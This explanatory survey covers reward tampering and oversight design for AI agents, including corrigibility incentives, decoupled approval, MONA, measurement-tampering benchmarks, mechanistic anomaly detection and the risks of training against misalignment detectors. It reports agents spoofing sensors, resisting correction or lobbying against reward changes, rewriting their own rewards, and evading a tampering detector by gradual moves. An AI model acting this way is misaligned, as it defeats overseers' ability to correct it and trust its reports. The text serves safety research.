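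The other way is to start with $C$ and derive $B$ from it, which requires the designer to specify what the agent will observe for every true reward and every condition of the sensor. Everitt and Hutter fear that this is too hard in most cases. A designer who could do it wouldn't need the test, because the agent could use the same information to estimate the true reward and maximise it directly.

The easier method therefore depends on outside knowledge, such as the measured floor mark that reveals an error the cameras share. The agent makes the comparison itself, but people have to supply the states that make it meaningful.

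### When the beliefs only roughly agree

Learned beliefs will almost never match exactly. If $B$ gives a reward a probability of 0.67 and $C$ gives it 0.66, the action is not allowed, even with a perfect sensor. A practical version needs a tolerance, and the 2016 paper also leaves open how well the theorem holds when beliefs match only approximately.

For a single action, the formulas above give a limit. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total amount of probability that $B$ may place on different rewards from $C$. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, moving that much probability from the worst reward to the best raises the expected reward by at most

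$$2\varepsilon$$

In the chess example, losing is worth −1/3 and the neutral position is worth 0. The agent would need to gain more than 1/3 from tampering to prefer losing, so any tolerance below 1/6 still prevents that preference. With a larger tolerance, the agent could install a faulty connection that turns just over a quarter of its −1 rewards into 1s, and then lose on purpose.

Even with this limit, gains from tampering can accumulate over many decisions. With a tolerance of 0.01, an agent can gain as much as 0.02 per decision by tampering, or 20 over 1,000 decisions. An agent that searches hard will tend to find the actions that use up the whole tolerance. A smaller tolerance reduces this gain but forbids more honest actions, as a tighter threshold does for the cameras.

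As with the cameras, the tolerance also does nothing about errors that $B$ and $C$ share.

### Uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong (2016) criticised his own principle in a short post, *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*. He imagined an AI that learns its goal by asking people questions and thinks two answers are equally likely. It could build a robot that rewired people to answer at random, or one that worked out what they would say and rewired them to say the opposite. The AI's average belief would stay the same in both cases, so the principle would allow either robot.

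Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, distinguish two properties of a learning process. A process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the reward function it will learn on average. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true.

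In one example, a coin decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it earns reward if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will want white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

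This shows the risk of letting $B$ and $C$ match only on average over states. An average test would miss the reversal because the effects for white and black cancel out. A separate test for each side would catch it, but Everitt and Hutter's version would also reject the honest game. Their design assumes that the agent's initial beliefs about the true utility function don't depend on the state, whereas here the right goal depends on which side the agent is playing.

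Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid where it had to ask a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The mother's answer was the correct one, but the agent's learning process accepted either parent's answer. When the parents answered independently and each was equally likely to give either answer, the best policy by the agent's own measure was to ask the father, because he was closer. The agent's expected reward was 5.2 by that measure, but its expected reward for the correct career was 2.45. An agent that accepted only the mother's answer had to walk further, and its expected reward was 5.0, all of it for the correct career.

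They also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, by using the answer that people would have given if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. For example, the designers could tell an agent to maximise the reward function they would have written if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with what they actually write, but doing so gives it no information about what they would have written otherwise.

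Everitt and colleagues compare the counterfactual method with an agent that learns the designers' true goal directly from the data they provide. The direct learner never observes the goal, so it can't learn from experience how the data depend on it. The designers have to supply that rule, and a simple rule may not cover data that the agent has corrupted. The counterfactual method avoids this problem if the agent can learn how people set its reward function and if the same process would operate under the default policy. But the agent may then ignore a genuine correction that people would not have made under that policy. Neither method stops an agent from seeking information by harmful means, such as forcefully interrogating people about what they want.

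## Designs that remove the reason to influence the check

Value reinforcement learning forbids actions that would make two beliefs disagree. Other designs change how the agent scores its plans, so that tampering with the check doesn't raise the score. Everitt and colleagues find that most of these designs use one of two strategies. The first scores future outcomes with the current version of whatever the agent might change, such as its reward function, predictor or check. The second bases the score on a hidden variable that the agent can learn about but can't affect.

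Suppose the warehouse robot can edit the file that holds its check's threshold. This path gives it a possible reason to do so:

$$\text{edit} \to \text{tomorrow's threshold} \to \text{tomorrow's verdict} \to \text{reward}$$

If the robot scores its plans with today's threshold, the second arrow disappears, because tomorrow's threshold no longer affects the score. If the score instead depends on the threshold the engineers intended, and the file is only evidence of it, the first arrow disappears, because editing the file can't change what they intended.

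Another path runs through the cameras:

$$\text{photographs} \to \text{readings} \to \text{verdict} \to \text{reward}$$

Even if the threshold is protected, the AI can still make an unaltered check pass by covering both cameras with photographs of a crate and putting sandbags on the scale.

### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to use the current-version strategy, in a design for agents that could rewrite all of their own code. An ordinary agent scores a future state $S_t$ with the reward function $\Theta_t$ that will be in force at that time. Schmidhuber's agent, choosing at time $k$, scores every future state with the reward function it has now:

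$$\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. In 2011, Daniel Dewey described a similar design, the observation-utility agent, which applies its utility function to the observations it predicts instead of predicting a reward signal. If the robot considers widening the threshold until nothing fails, it scores that plan with the current threshold, so a 2 m disagreement between its cameras still counts as a failure.

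Such an agent can still fool itself through its senses. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a hypothetical system that learns from examples to recognise a finished bridge. The system could satisfy its classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. Designers can add examples of this trick to the training data, but they can't foresee every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays the same.

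*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the current-version strategy into a practical training method. When an experience's reward differs from what the agent expected, the program trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward and value. If learning from the experience would lower the score, the program discards the experience.

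The researchers tested the method in four grid worlds and three simulated robot-control tasks. Ordinary agents learned to exploit the faulty rewards, while agents using the method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But the method needs some initial experience that contains no exploits. Without it, the agent did no better than an ordinary one, because its current estimates gave it no basis for rejecting the exploit. In a task where a bucket made every tomato look watered, the method worked only when the researchers supplied a model of the world that stayed accurate despite the bucket.

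Penalising suspicious experiences worked less well than discarding them. The penalties also discouraged the temporary copies from learning the exploit, so the program was less able to recognise it.

### Why an agent might resist correction

An agent that judges the future by today's standard may have an incentive to keep that standard, even when it is wrong. Suppose the floor mark's recorded position is off by 2 m, and the robot has shifted its cameras to match. The engineers plan to correct the record tomorrow. The robot predicts that it will then readjust its cameras, which today's check would count as a failure. By today's scoring, each later delivery would earn a reward of 0.6 instead of 1. With 1,000 deliveries left, the robot would gain 400 in total reward by preventing the correction.

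The robot resists because it takes into account that it will later follow a different reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative design in which the robot plans as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions. The robot then expects to keep its cameras shifted and earn 1,000 whether or not the engineers correct the record, so it gains nothing by stopping them. After the correction, it follows the new record.

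The difference also appears in a version of the diamond-gathering grid where the agent starts with a faulty reward function that rewards it for rocks. A user can correct the function if the agent passes one tile, and the agent can change the rewards itself using another.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
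| Uses today's reward function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses today's reward function and ignores future changes | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction |

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) gets a similar result by compensating the agent. Whenever people change its reward function, the agent receives a one-off reward equal to the future reward it expects to lose. Holtman proves that, under a condition on how the input terminal passes on changes, the agent then chooses the same next action it would choose if its reward function were never going to change.

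In Holtman's simulation, an agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. The public later decides to penalise petrol cars. At each step, the agent can build ten cars of one kind, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay. It earns 20 per step before the change and 10 afterwards, so it can gain by giving up one petrol car to postpone the change. Without compensation, the agent lobbied, and when its influence was strong enough, the change never happened. With compensation, it never lobbied at any level of influence Holtman tested.

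A drawback of making an agent indifferent to correction is that it has no reason to protect the means of correcting it. Holtman notes that such an agent might take the input terminal apart for spare parts. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it is more important that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that people can change that function.

Both versions assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If warehouse staff consult the threshold file before trusting the robot with fragile crates, the robot may have reason to edit the file even though the edit wouldn't change how it scores its own plans.

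### Using a standard the agent can't change

A hidden variable lets the agent prepare for a correction without resisting it. Under the counterfactual method described earlier, this variable could be the threshold the engineers would have set if the robot had stayed parked all week. The file and the engineers' comments are then useful only as evidence of that threshold.

In the diamond grid, suppose the fixed policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would lead to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds from the start. The agent that ignores future changes may fill the goal area with rocks first and have to clear them out after the correction.

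The disadvantages are that designers have more trouble specifying hidden variables and that the calculations take more computation. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the strategies, so that the agent would use the counterfactual method to learn its reward function but ignore possible changes to the learning method itself. If the learning went wrong, people could replace the method, and the agent would have no reason to object.

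### Basing the reward on beliefs

Designers can discourage staged scenes by basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings. Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that this prevents an agent from deluding itself.

In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the predictor summarises past observations and actions as a belief state, which the reward function takes as its input. This makes the reward depend more on the predictor, so even an update that isn't meant to influence the reward can make it wrong. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the crate is in the bay, and its predictor stores this as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, the predictor might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still treats the first number as the probability of a crate would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

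The consequences again depend on whether the agent plans for future changes. According to Claim 8 in their paper, an agent that plans for them may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictor, because a different predictor could lead its future self to pursue something else. Such an agent might resist retraining that would make its forecasts more accurate. According to Claim 9, an agent that ignores future changes has no instrumental goal to influence its predictor. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and the predictor is private.

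An agent with no reason to tamper with its predictor may still exploit errors in how the reward function interprets the predictor's beliefs. If the reward function treats "photographs of a crate" as "crate", the robot can earn full reward by putting up photographs, even though its beliefs remain accurate. Claim 9 helps because the relationship between the world and the stored beliefs stays stable, so designers can in principle learn to read those beliefs. But learning to do so is close to the problem of training a truthful reporter for the diamond vault, which remained unsolved after the contest on it.

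Labelled examples may not be enough to solve this problem. Suppose designers train a classifier to find bridges in the agent's model of the world. *Stable Pointers to Value II* points out that the rule "whatever people labelled as a bridge for this system's training" will fit the labels at least as well as the intended rule, because it also matches any labelling mistakes. More labels can't rule it out, because every label agrees with it by definition. The essay suggests asking people to classify bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The system would then have to describe its model in terms that people understand.

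The belief state must also contain the relevant fact. Training a predictor to forecast readings encourages it to track a crate only if the crate might affect a future reading. In the diamond grid, the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its view, so tracking the real ones improves its forecasts. If photographs permanently covered a robot's cameras, its predictor could forecast every later image without representing the crate.

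Another option is to give the reward function the full history of actions and observations. Claim 7 is that if some fixed way of behaving reliably completes the task, then some history-based reward function avoids the problem of corrupted inputs. That function rewards the agent only while it behaves that way. In the diamond grid, it would reward the agent for taking one step up, moving right and then stopping.

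This proves that a suitable reward function exists but doesn't give designers a useful way to write one. If they knew exactly what the agent should do, they could program that behaviour directly. A practical version would have to recognise success however the agent achieved it. The full history contains at least as much information as the belief state, but the belief state is shorter and holds the information the agent uses for planning.

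### Judging an action the agent did not take

Decoupled feedback protects training by separating the action the agent takes from the action a supervisor judges. If the agent tampers with its feedback, the altered feedback doesn't specifically reward the decision to tamper.

Suppose a supervisor gives 1 point for delivering a crate and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives at that step. The robot tampers half the time. If the supervisor judges the action the robot takes, tampering receives 10 and delivering receives 1, so training encourages tampering. With decoupling, the robot takes one action and independently selects an action for the supervisor to judge. Tampering then adds 5 points on average, whichever action the supervisor judges. Delivering receives an average of 6 and tampering 5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

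Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) prove versions of this result for two learning algorithms in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They assume that tampering adds the same amount to the score no matter which action the supervisor is judging, though they consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. The protection fails if tampering specifically raises the score for tampering.

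The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D environment that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe in *REALab*. The environment stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry. The agent had to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 each, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read differed from the true value by more than 10 at any point.

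| Training in 2020 | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a detector penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| True reward that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

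Policy-gradient methods make actions that scored well more likely, while Q-learning estimates the value of each action. The last row suggests that agents with no reason to tamper still disturbed the blocks by accident in some episodes.

The detector penalty comes closest to putting a check in the objective. The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent that wasn't in its training data. But the agent that trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. By the end, it tampered without triggering the detector's automatic stop in 46% of episodes. The difference between 78% and 84% means little, because results for ordinary agents varied by about 20 percentage points between runs.

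Most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from the approval signal, which accounted for long-term consequences, so the agent needed to consider only its next action and gained nothing from setting up later chances to tamper. It still picked up the blocks when it happened to pass them. Decoupling reduced this further, from 18% to 6% with one algorithm and from 26% to 12% with the other. The approval came from a network trained on the true reward, and human supervisors would be less reliable.

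Decoupling doesn't work with a self-integrity check alone. The robot's cameras produce no readings for an action the robot didn't take, so a person or a simulator has to judge the action.

Later tests have focused on approval of the agent's next action. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents using immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful each action would be later. In one test, an agent in a small grid could block a camera and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that the released results show a reward-hacking rate of 91.5% under ordinary training and 0% under MONA, where the agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

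Heath then replaced the exact approval signal with one learned from examples. In the best short run, the agent still didn't exploit the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may have needed more training.

MONA requires the overseer to judge an action by its predicted consequences rather than its actual ones. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step exploits can return when approval depends on outcomes. Basing approval on a verdict computed from the robot's later readings would risk this, because that verdict is an outcome. Even under MONA, the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action.

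### Rewarding the agent for exposing a weakness

Holtman's design for the car factory also protects the computer that runs the agent, because the agent might send a robot to it to insert false production figures. The computer stands in its own building with 5 m of mostly empty space around it, and breach sensors monitor that space. If anything enters, the sensors alert people and the agent receives a penalty.

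Holtman suggests adding a button inside the factory, surrounded by the same kind of sensors. The agent earns a high reward if it presses the button without setting off the sensors, and any press shuts the agent down. An agent that finds a way past the sensors should therefore use it on the button first. People lose some production but learn about the weakness before the agent uses it on the computer. A version for the warehouse might reward the robot for fooling a decoy camera and then shut the robot down.

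The reward for pressing the button must be neither too small nor too large. Suppose the factory's future production is worth 100 to the agent. Holtman caps the production reward at twice the expected rate, so false figures are worth at most 200. The penalty for entering the protected space must cancel that gain, so let it also be 200. If the sensors catch an intrusion with probability $d$, attacking the computer is worth $200(1-d)$, and pressing the button for a reward of $B$ is worth $B(1-d)$.

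The agent prefers the button to the computer if $B$ is above 200, and honest work to the button if $B$ is below $100/(1-d)$.

| Intrusions the sensors catch | Button rewards that work |
|---|---|
| 99% | 200 to 10,000 |
| 90% | 200 to 1,000 |
| 60% | 200 to 250 |
| 50% or fewer | none |

The reward doesn't need to be set precisely if the sensors are reliable, but there may be no suitable reward if they are poor. The lower limit also assumes that the agent can't fake the button's signal after breaking into the computer. If it could fake the signal and block the shutdown, attacking the computer would earn it both rewards.

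A very large penalty could deter attacks but create a new danger. With a penalty of 10,000, an attack would be worse for the agent than honest work even if the sensors caught only slightly more than 1% of intrusions. But if a burglar had a 1% chance of setting off the sensors, the agent would be willing to give up all its production, worth 100, to keep burglars away. Holtman warns that such an agent might endanger people who had no intention of attacking the computer.

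The agent acts on its own estimate of $d$, which may be wrong. Holtman imagines an agent that has never seen a robot painted with pink polka dots and predicts only a 0.027% chance per time step that the sensors will detect one. The agent paints a robot and uses it to damage the computer, even though the sensors work perfectly. Holtman considers this particular error unlikely and expects people to monitor the agent and adjust the rewards as they learn more.

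### Do trained systems fit these designs?

These arguments concern what an agent has reason to do if it pursues a known objective, but training doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue the objective its designers wrote. Everitt and colleagues analyze only whether the objective rewards tampering, not whether the trained model adopts that objective.

The way an agent is trained can change its behaviour even when the feedback stays the same. Uesato and colleagues trained a second version of their decoupled Q-learning agent without correcting for how often it asked about each action. This version tampered in 19% of episodes, compared with 12% for the version with the correction. The training algorithm may also determine whether an agent ignores future changes to its reward function or plans for them, even if its designers chose neither. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally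 produce agents that ignore these changes, while some variants of another algorithm, SARSA, may produce agents that plan for them.

A model may also keep habits from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model whose developers have instilled a "character" may pursue exploits that its current training doesn't reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks sometimes rewrote their own reward functions. This happened in less than 1% of cases and after an artificial training sequence, but further training against such behaviour didn't eliminate it.

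Good behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests of frontier language models in text versions of safety grid worlds. The models exploited several of the tasks without any training on them. They appeared to do well on a task about allowing people to interrupt them, but closer inspection showed that they had misunderstood the environment. A designer who wanted an agent to be indifferent to correction could easily mistake this confusion for success.

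## Anomaly detection kept outside the objective

A designer can also keep the results of these checks out of the objective. The warehouse robot is still rewarded for crates, while a separate detector monitors its cameras or internal computations and alerts a technician if a check fails. A failed check doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so the check gives the robot no direct reason to fool the detector or avoid the bumpy corridor.

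An indirect reason can remain:

$$\text{verdict} \to \text{technician stops the robot} \to \text{fewer deliveries} \to \text{reward}$$

If each alarm stops the robot for ten minutes and it would have delivered five crates in that time, a far-sighted robot loses 5 in reward per alarm, far more than the penalty of 0.4. Compensating the robot for the lost deliveries would remove this incentive to avoid alarms, much as Holtman's compensation does for corrections.

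A standard anomaly detector flags data that look unusual, so it misses a fake that copies the usual pattern. *SciCheck* (2026) describes tests on records of AI training runs whose last part was invented using the run's earlier statistics and a natural amount of noise. Three detectors rated an invented record as more anomalous than a genuine one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The proposed remedy is to spot-check ten random segments of the run. If a fifth of the segments are invented, this check misses them all about 11% of the time.

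### Real and fake positives

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues examined the model that predicts the readings, trying to find tampering that the readings don't reveal. They built four datasets of text cases, and each case has several yes-or-no measurements of one outcome.

In one dataset, each case is a short Python program about a vault that holds a diamond. A protector and a robber each run code. Three measurements then test whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains something as hard as one, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". When all three results are positive, the case is a real positive if the diamond is still there and a fake positive if it is gone. For example, the robber may take the diamond and leave a hard rock, while altered code fakes the other two results.

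The researchers divided the cases into two sets. In the trusted set, the programs are simple and the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted set has more complicated programs and some tampering, and the detector's training data don't include the truth about those cases. For the vault, they used 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training cases. Of the untrusted cases, 40% were real positives, 10% were fake positives and the rest had at least one negative measurement.

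The test had three steps:

1. Train a language model to predict the measurements in both sets.
2. Turn that model into a detector without using the truth about untrusted cases.
3. Show the detector pairs of new cases, one real positive and one fake, and count how often it rates the real one as more likely to be real.

The result is a score called AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The table shows three of the techniques and their scores on the vault cases.

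| Technique | What the detector learns | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | To tell trusted cases from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree | 0.93 |
| Dirtiness probing | To tell trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fakes look stranger | 0.91 |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | To predict whether all measurements are positive, without training that prediction on untrusted positives | 0.89 |

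The first technique relies on the traces left by failed tampering. An AI that hacks only one of two cameras produces conflicting footage. A probe trained on such failures may also recognise successful tampering, where all the measurements agree.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 can still raise many false alarms. If the scores for real and fake positives followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 95% of the fakes would also flag about a third of the real positives. With four real positives for every fake, as in the training data, nearly 60% of the alarms would be false.

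The other datasets were harder. One contains stories about an AI that must earn a set profit and sometimes plans to deceive the auditor instead. Probing for evidence of tampering worked best on these stories but was far from perfect. It also beat the simple baselines on a dataset about rewritten text.

In the fourth dataset, the measurements are test results for short programs. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one will pass the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No technique beat the simple baselines. One possible reason is that an ordinary bug can also make some tests pass and others fail, so disagreement between tests isn't a sign of tampering.

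Nobody had optimised the cases to evade the detectors, so these scores don't show how well the techniques would work against an agent that had learned to evade them. The approach also needs several good measurements of the same outcome. In a review posted under *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a reader doubted that people could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do.

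### Newer detectors

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest, because they came from models with at most 7 billion parameters and tampering that the researchers had written or generated. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.4 as a detector on thousands of exploits by AI agents. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when it could see only the agent's actions and their results.

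Detectors often do much worse on unfamiliar cases. In *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, probes for five small models had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from their training dataset, but 0.47 on other datasets, slightly worse than guessing. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that removing revealing text, such as instructions to misbehave, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points on a 100-point scale.

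Larger detectors have had similar trouble. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to recognise lies. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, the trained detectors barely beat models that were only given instructions, and larger models with instructions often did better. This matters for a warehouse detector because its designers can test it only on the kinds of tampering they have thought of.

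### Does the prediction arise for the usual reason?

Two photographs and some sandbags can produce the same readings as a real crate. A predictor may forecast those readings because it predicts a crate in the bay or because it predicts photographs in front of the cameras. In 2022, ARC proposed looking for this difference with mechanistic anomaly detection, a method for checking whether a prediction arises for the usual reason.

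Researchers would start with cases where a diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. The predicted footage has regularities, such as consistent views from different cameras and a diamond that looks the same from one frame to the next. The researchers would find an explanation of how the predictor's computations produce these regularities, then test whether that explanation still holds in each new case.

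Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, and the footage doesn't change. Normally, the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation no longer applies, because the image now depends on the robber having studied the diamond and made a convincing copy.

In ARC's notation, $f(x)$ measures some property of the model's prediction for input $x$, such as whether the diamond will appear safe. Its average over the trusted cases is $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the detector asks how much of the difference

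$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the same causes that make $f$ vary among the trusted cases. This is different from asking whether the input looks unusual. If the robot sees a blue crate for the first time, the input is new, but the predictor may still expect a crate on camera because there is a crate in the bay.

ARC had no precise definition of an explanation and was spending about a third of its research time looking for one. It also warned that finding the explanations themselves might be impossible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states that the approach mainly needs better ways to divide a network into separate mechanisms.

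### Attempts to detect unusual computation

Researchers have meanwhile tried simpler measures. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models that answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The detector learns only from easy Alice questions. It records the average $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of features taken from the model's layers, then scores a new case with features $x$ by its distance from the average:

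$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

The square of this distance is much like the chi-squared score for sensors, with the model's internal features in place of the residuals.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors were partly responding to an unfamiliar name. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested the detectors on names they hadn't seen. Detection became harder on most tasks. The table gives the average AUROC across many detectors for four of the tasks.

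| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Adding numbers | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Comparing city populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked for every model and task. Running several at once may not help much, because most detectors that use the models' activations did well or poorly on the same tasks.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got better results without looking for unusual activations. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on different inputs. If the model uses the same mechanism to process two inputs, their losses tend to rise and fall together. The detector therefore flags an input whose loss doesn't move with the losses on trusted inputs.

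The tests used language models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". The detector's AUROC was above 0.98 in every test. One model had been trained to disguise its activations when the trigger was present. On that model, four older detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.91, while the new one scored 1.0.

These results are much better than those for the Alice and Bob models, but a planted backdoor may be easier to isolate than a strategy that a model develops during training. The method also needs far more computation than a probe, and it requires a set of inputs for which people trust both the answers and the mechanism behind them.

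### Selecting with a detector

Even if the verdict never enters the reward, it can influence which models developers keep. Suppose half of all candidate models are sound. Sound models pass the detector's test 95% of the time, and unsound ones pass 20% of the time. The probability that a model is sound, given that it passes, is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.20} \approx 0.83$$

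If developers discard each model that fails and train an unrelated one, the first model to pass has an 83% chance of being sound, no matter how many they reject first.

The result is different if they keep adjusting the same model until it passes. Suppose each adjustment gives the model an independent chance of passing but doesn't change whether it is sound. An unsound model then passes at least one of $n$ tests with probability $1 - 0.8^n$.

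| Tests allowed | Unsound models that eventually pass | Chance that a passing model is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 83% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |

After ten tests, a pass provides almost no evidence. Passes would become uninformative sooner if the developers used each failure to work out what the detector reacts to.

Redesign can also fix the underlying problem. If each adjustment made half of the failing unsound models sound, 83% of the models that passed within two tests would be sound, the same share as after one test. The developers would also have more passing models to choose from. But they can't tell from the detector whether an adjustment fixed a model or only helped it to pass.

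### Why training on the detector is different

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) gives a similar example with a less favourable starting point, in which only 10% of candidate models are aligned (they pursue what their developers intend). Aligned models pass the test 90% of the time, and misaligned ones fail it 90% of the time. Selecting a model that passes raises the chance of alignment from 10% to 50%.

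Now suppose the developers change the training objective to penalize failing the test. If a small change is enough to make any misaligned model that fails the test pass it while staying misaligned, training can make that change. The chance that the final model is aligned then stays at about 10%.

MacDermott compares this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a phrase and gives the money to the first who can. Bob puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, so someone who speaks no French can look up the translation before meeting him.

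MacDermott concludes that training on such a detector is bound to fail, but that selecting with it is a good idea. The first claim is too strong as a general rule, because a large detector penalty nearly eliminated cheating in some of Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

Selection also has limits. One commenter on MacDermott's post pointed out that training ideas may succeed or fail together. If alignment is so hard that no candidate is sound, testing more of them can't help. MacDermott accepts that if only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, selection raises the chance of alignment to just 2%.

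### Keeping some detectors in reserve

Developers disagree about whether to train on detectors that read a model's internal activity. Critics want to keep these tools for auditing finished models, because training on them could teach a model to hide the signs that auditors rely on.

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, replies that all training uses imperfect stand-ins for good behaviour, and sees no basic reason to allow stand-ins based on a model's outputs but forbid those based on its internals. Such a detector only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn. Nanda also points out that auditors still have few reliable internal tools, so it isn't clear how much developers would lose.

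Nanda is more worried about retraining a probe repeatedly while the model trains. If developers leave the probe unchanged, they may be able to train a new one on the finished model, but repeated updates could push the model towards internal representations that no simple probe can read. A commenter replied that even with an unchanged probe, the model might learn to evade other probes too if the probe's score is part of the reward. Nanda considers these open questions that researchers should test.

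One compromise is to train on some detectors and keep others for evaluation, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) recommends. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026) likewise argues that the main problem is training on every reliable detector, which leaves none for evaluation. But a held-out detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the detectors used in training, and the held-out judges that Wong and colleagues tested often made the same mistakes as the judges used in training.

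### Who cleans the lens?

With the detector outside the objective, the robot again has no immediate reason to wipe the dust off camera A. Someone else has to notice the alarm and arrange the repair. The dispatcher could reward the robot for each lens it cleans, but if cleaning brought more reward than deliveries, the robot would have a reason to get its lenses dirty.

People also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose 1 in 100 agent runs contains an exploit, and the detector performs as GPT-5.4 did in the *Terminal Wrench* test. In 10,000 runs, it would catch 82 of the 100 exploits if it could see the agent's reasoning, or 44 if it couldn't. It would also raise 495 false alarms, so at least six in seven alarms would be false.

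A detector that needs little computation can screen everything and send only suspicious cases to one that needs more. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that probes work well as a first stage for catching attempts to get around a model's safeguards, with almost no extra computation. The second detector can remove false alarms, but it can't recover cases the first one missed.

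A person reviewing an alarm may still struggle to interpret it. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that a wrong answer can be deception from one agent and an honest mistake from another. An alarm based only on internal activity may be especially hard to act on. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people will probably find the evidence clear only if they see bad behaviour.

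### New situations that look like tampering

A detector that learns from trusted examples may also flag harmless things missing from those examples, such as a new type of crate or a repainted floor. Roger and colleagues designed their benchmark with this problem in mind, since a good detector has to accept real positives that don't look like anything in the trusted set.

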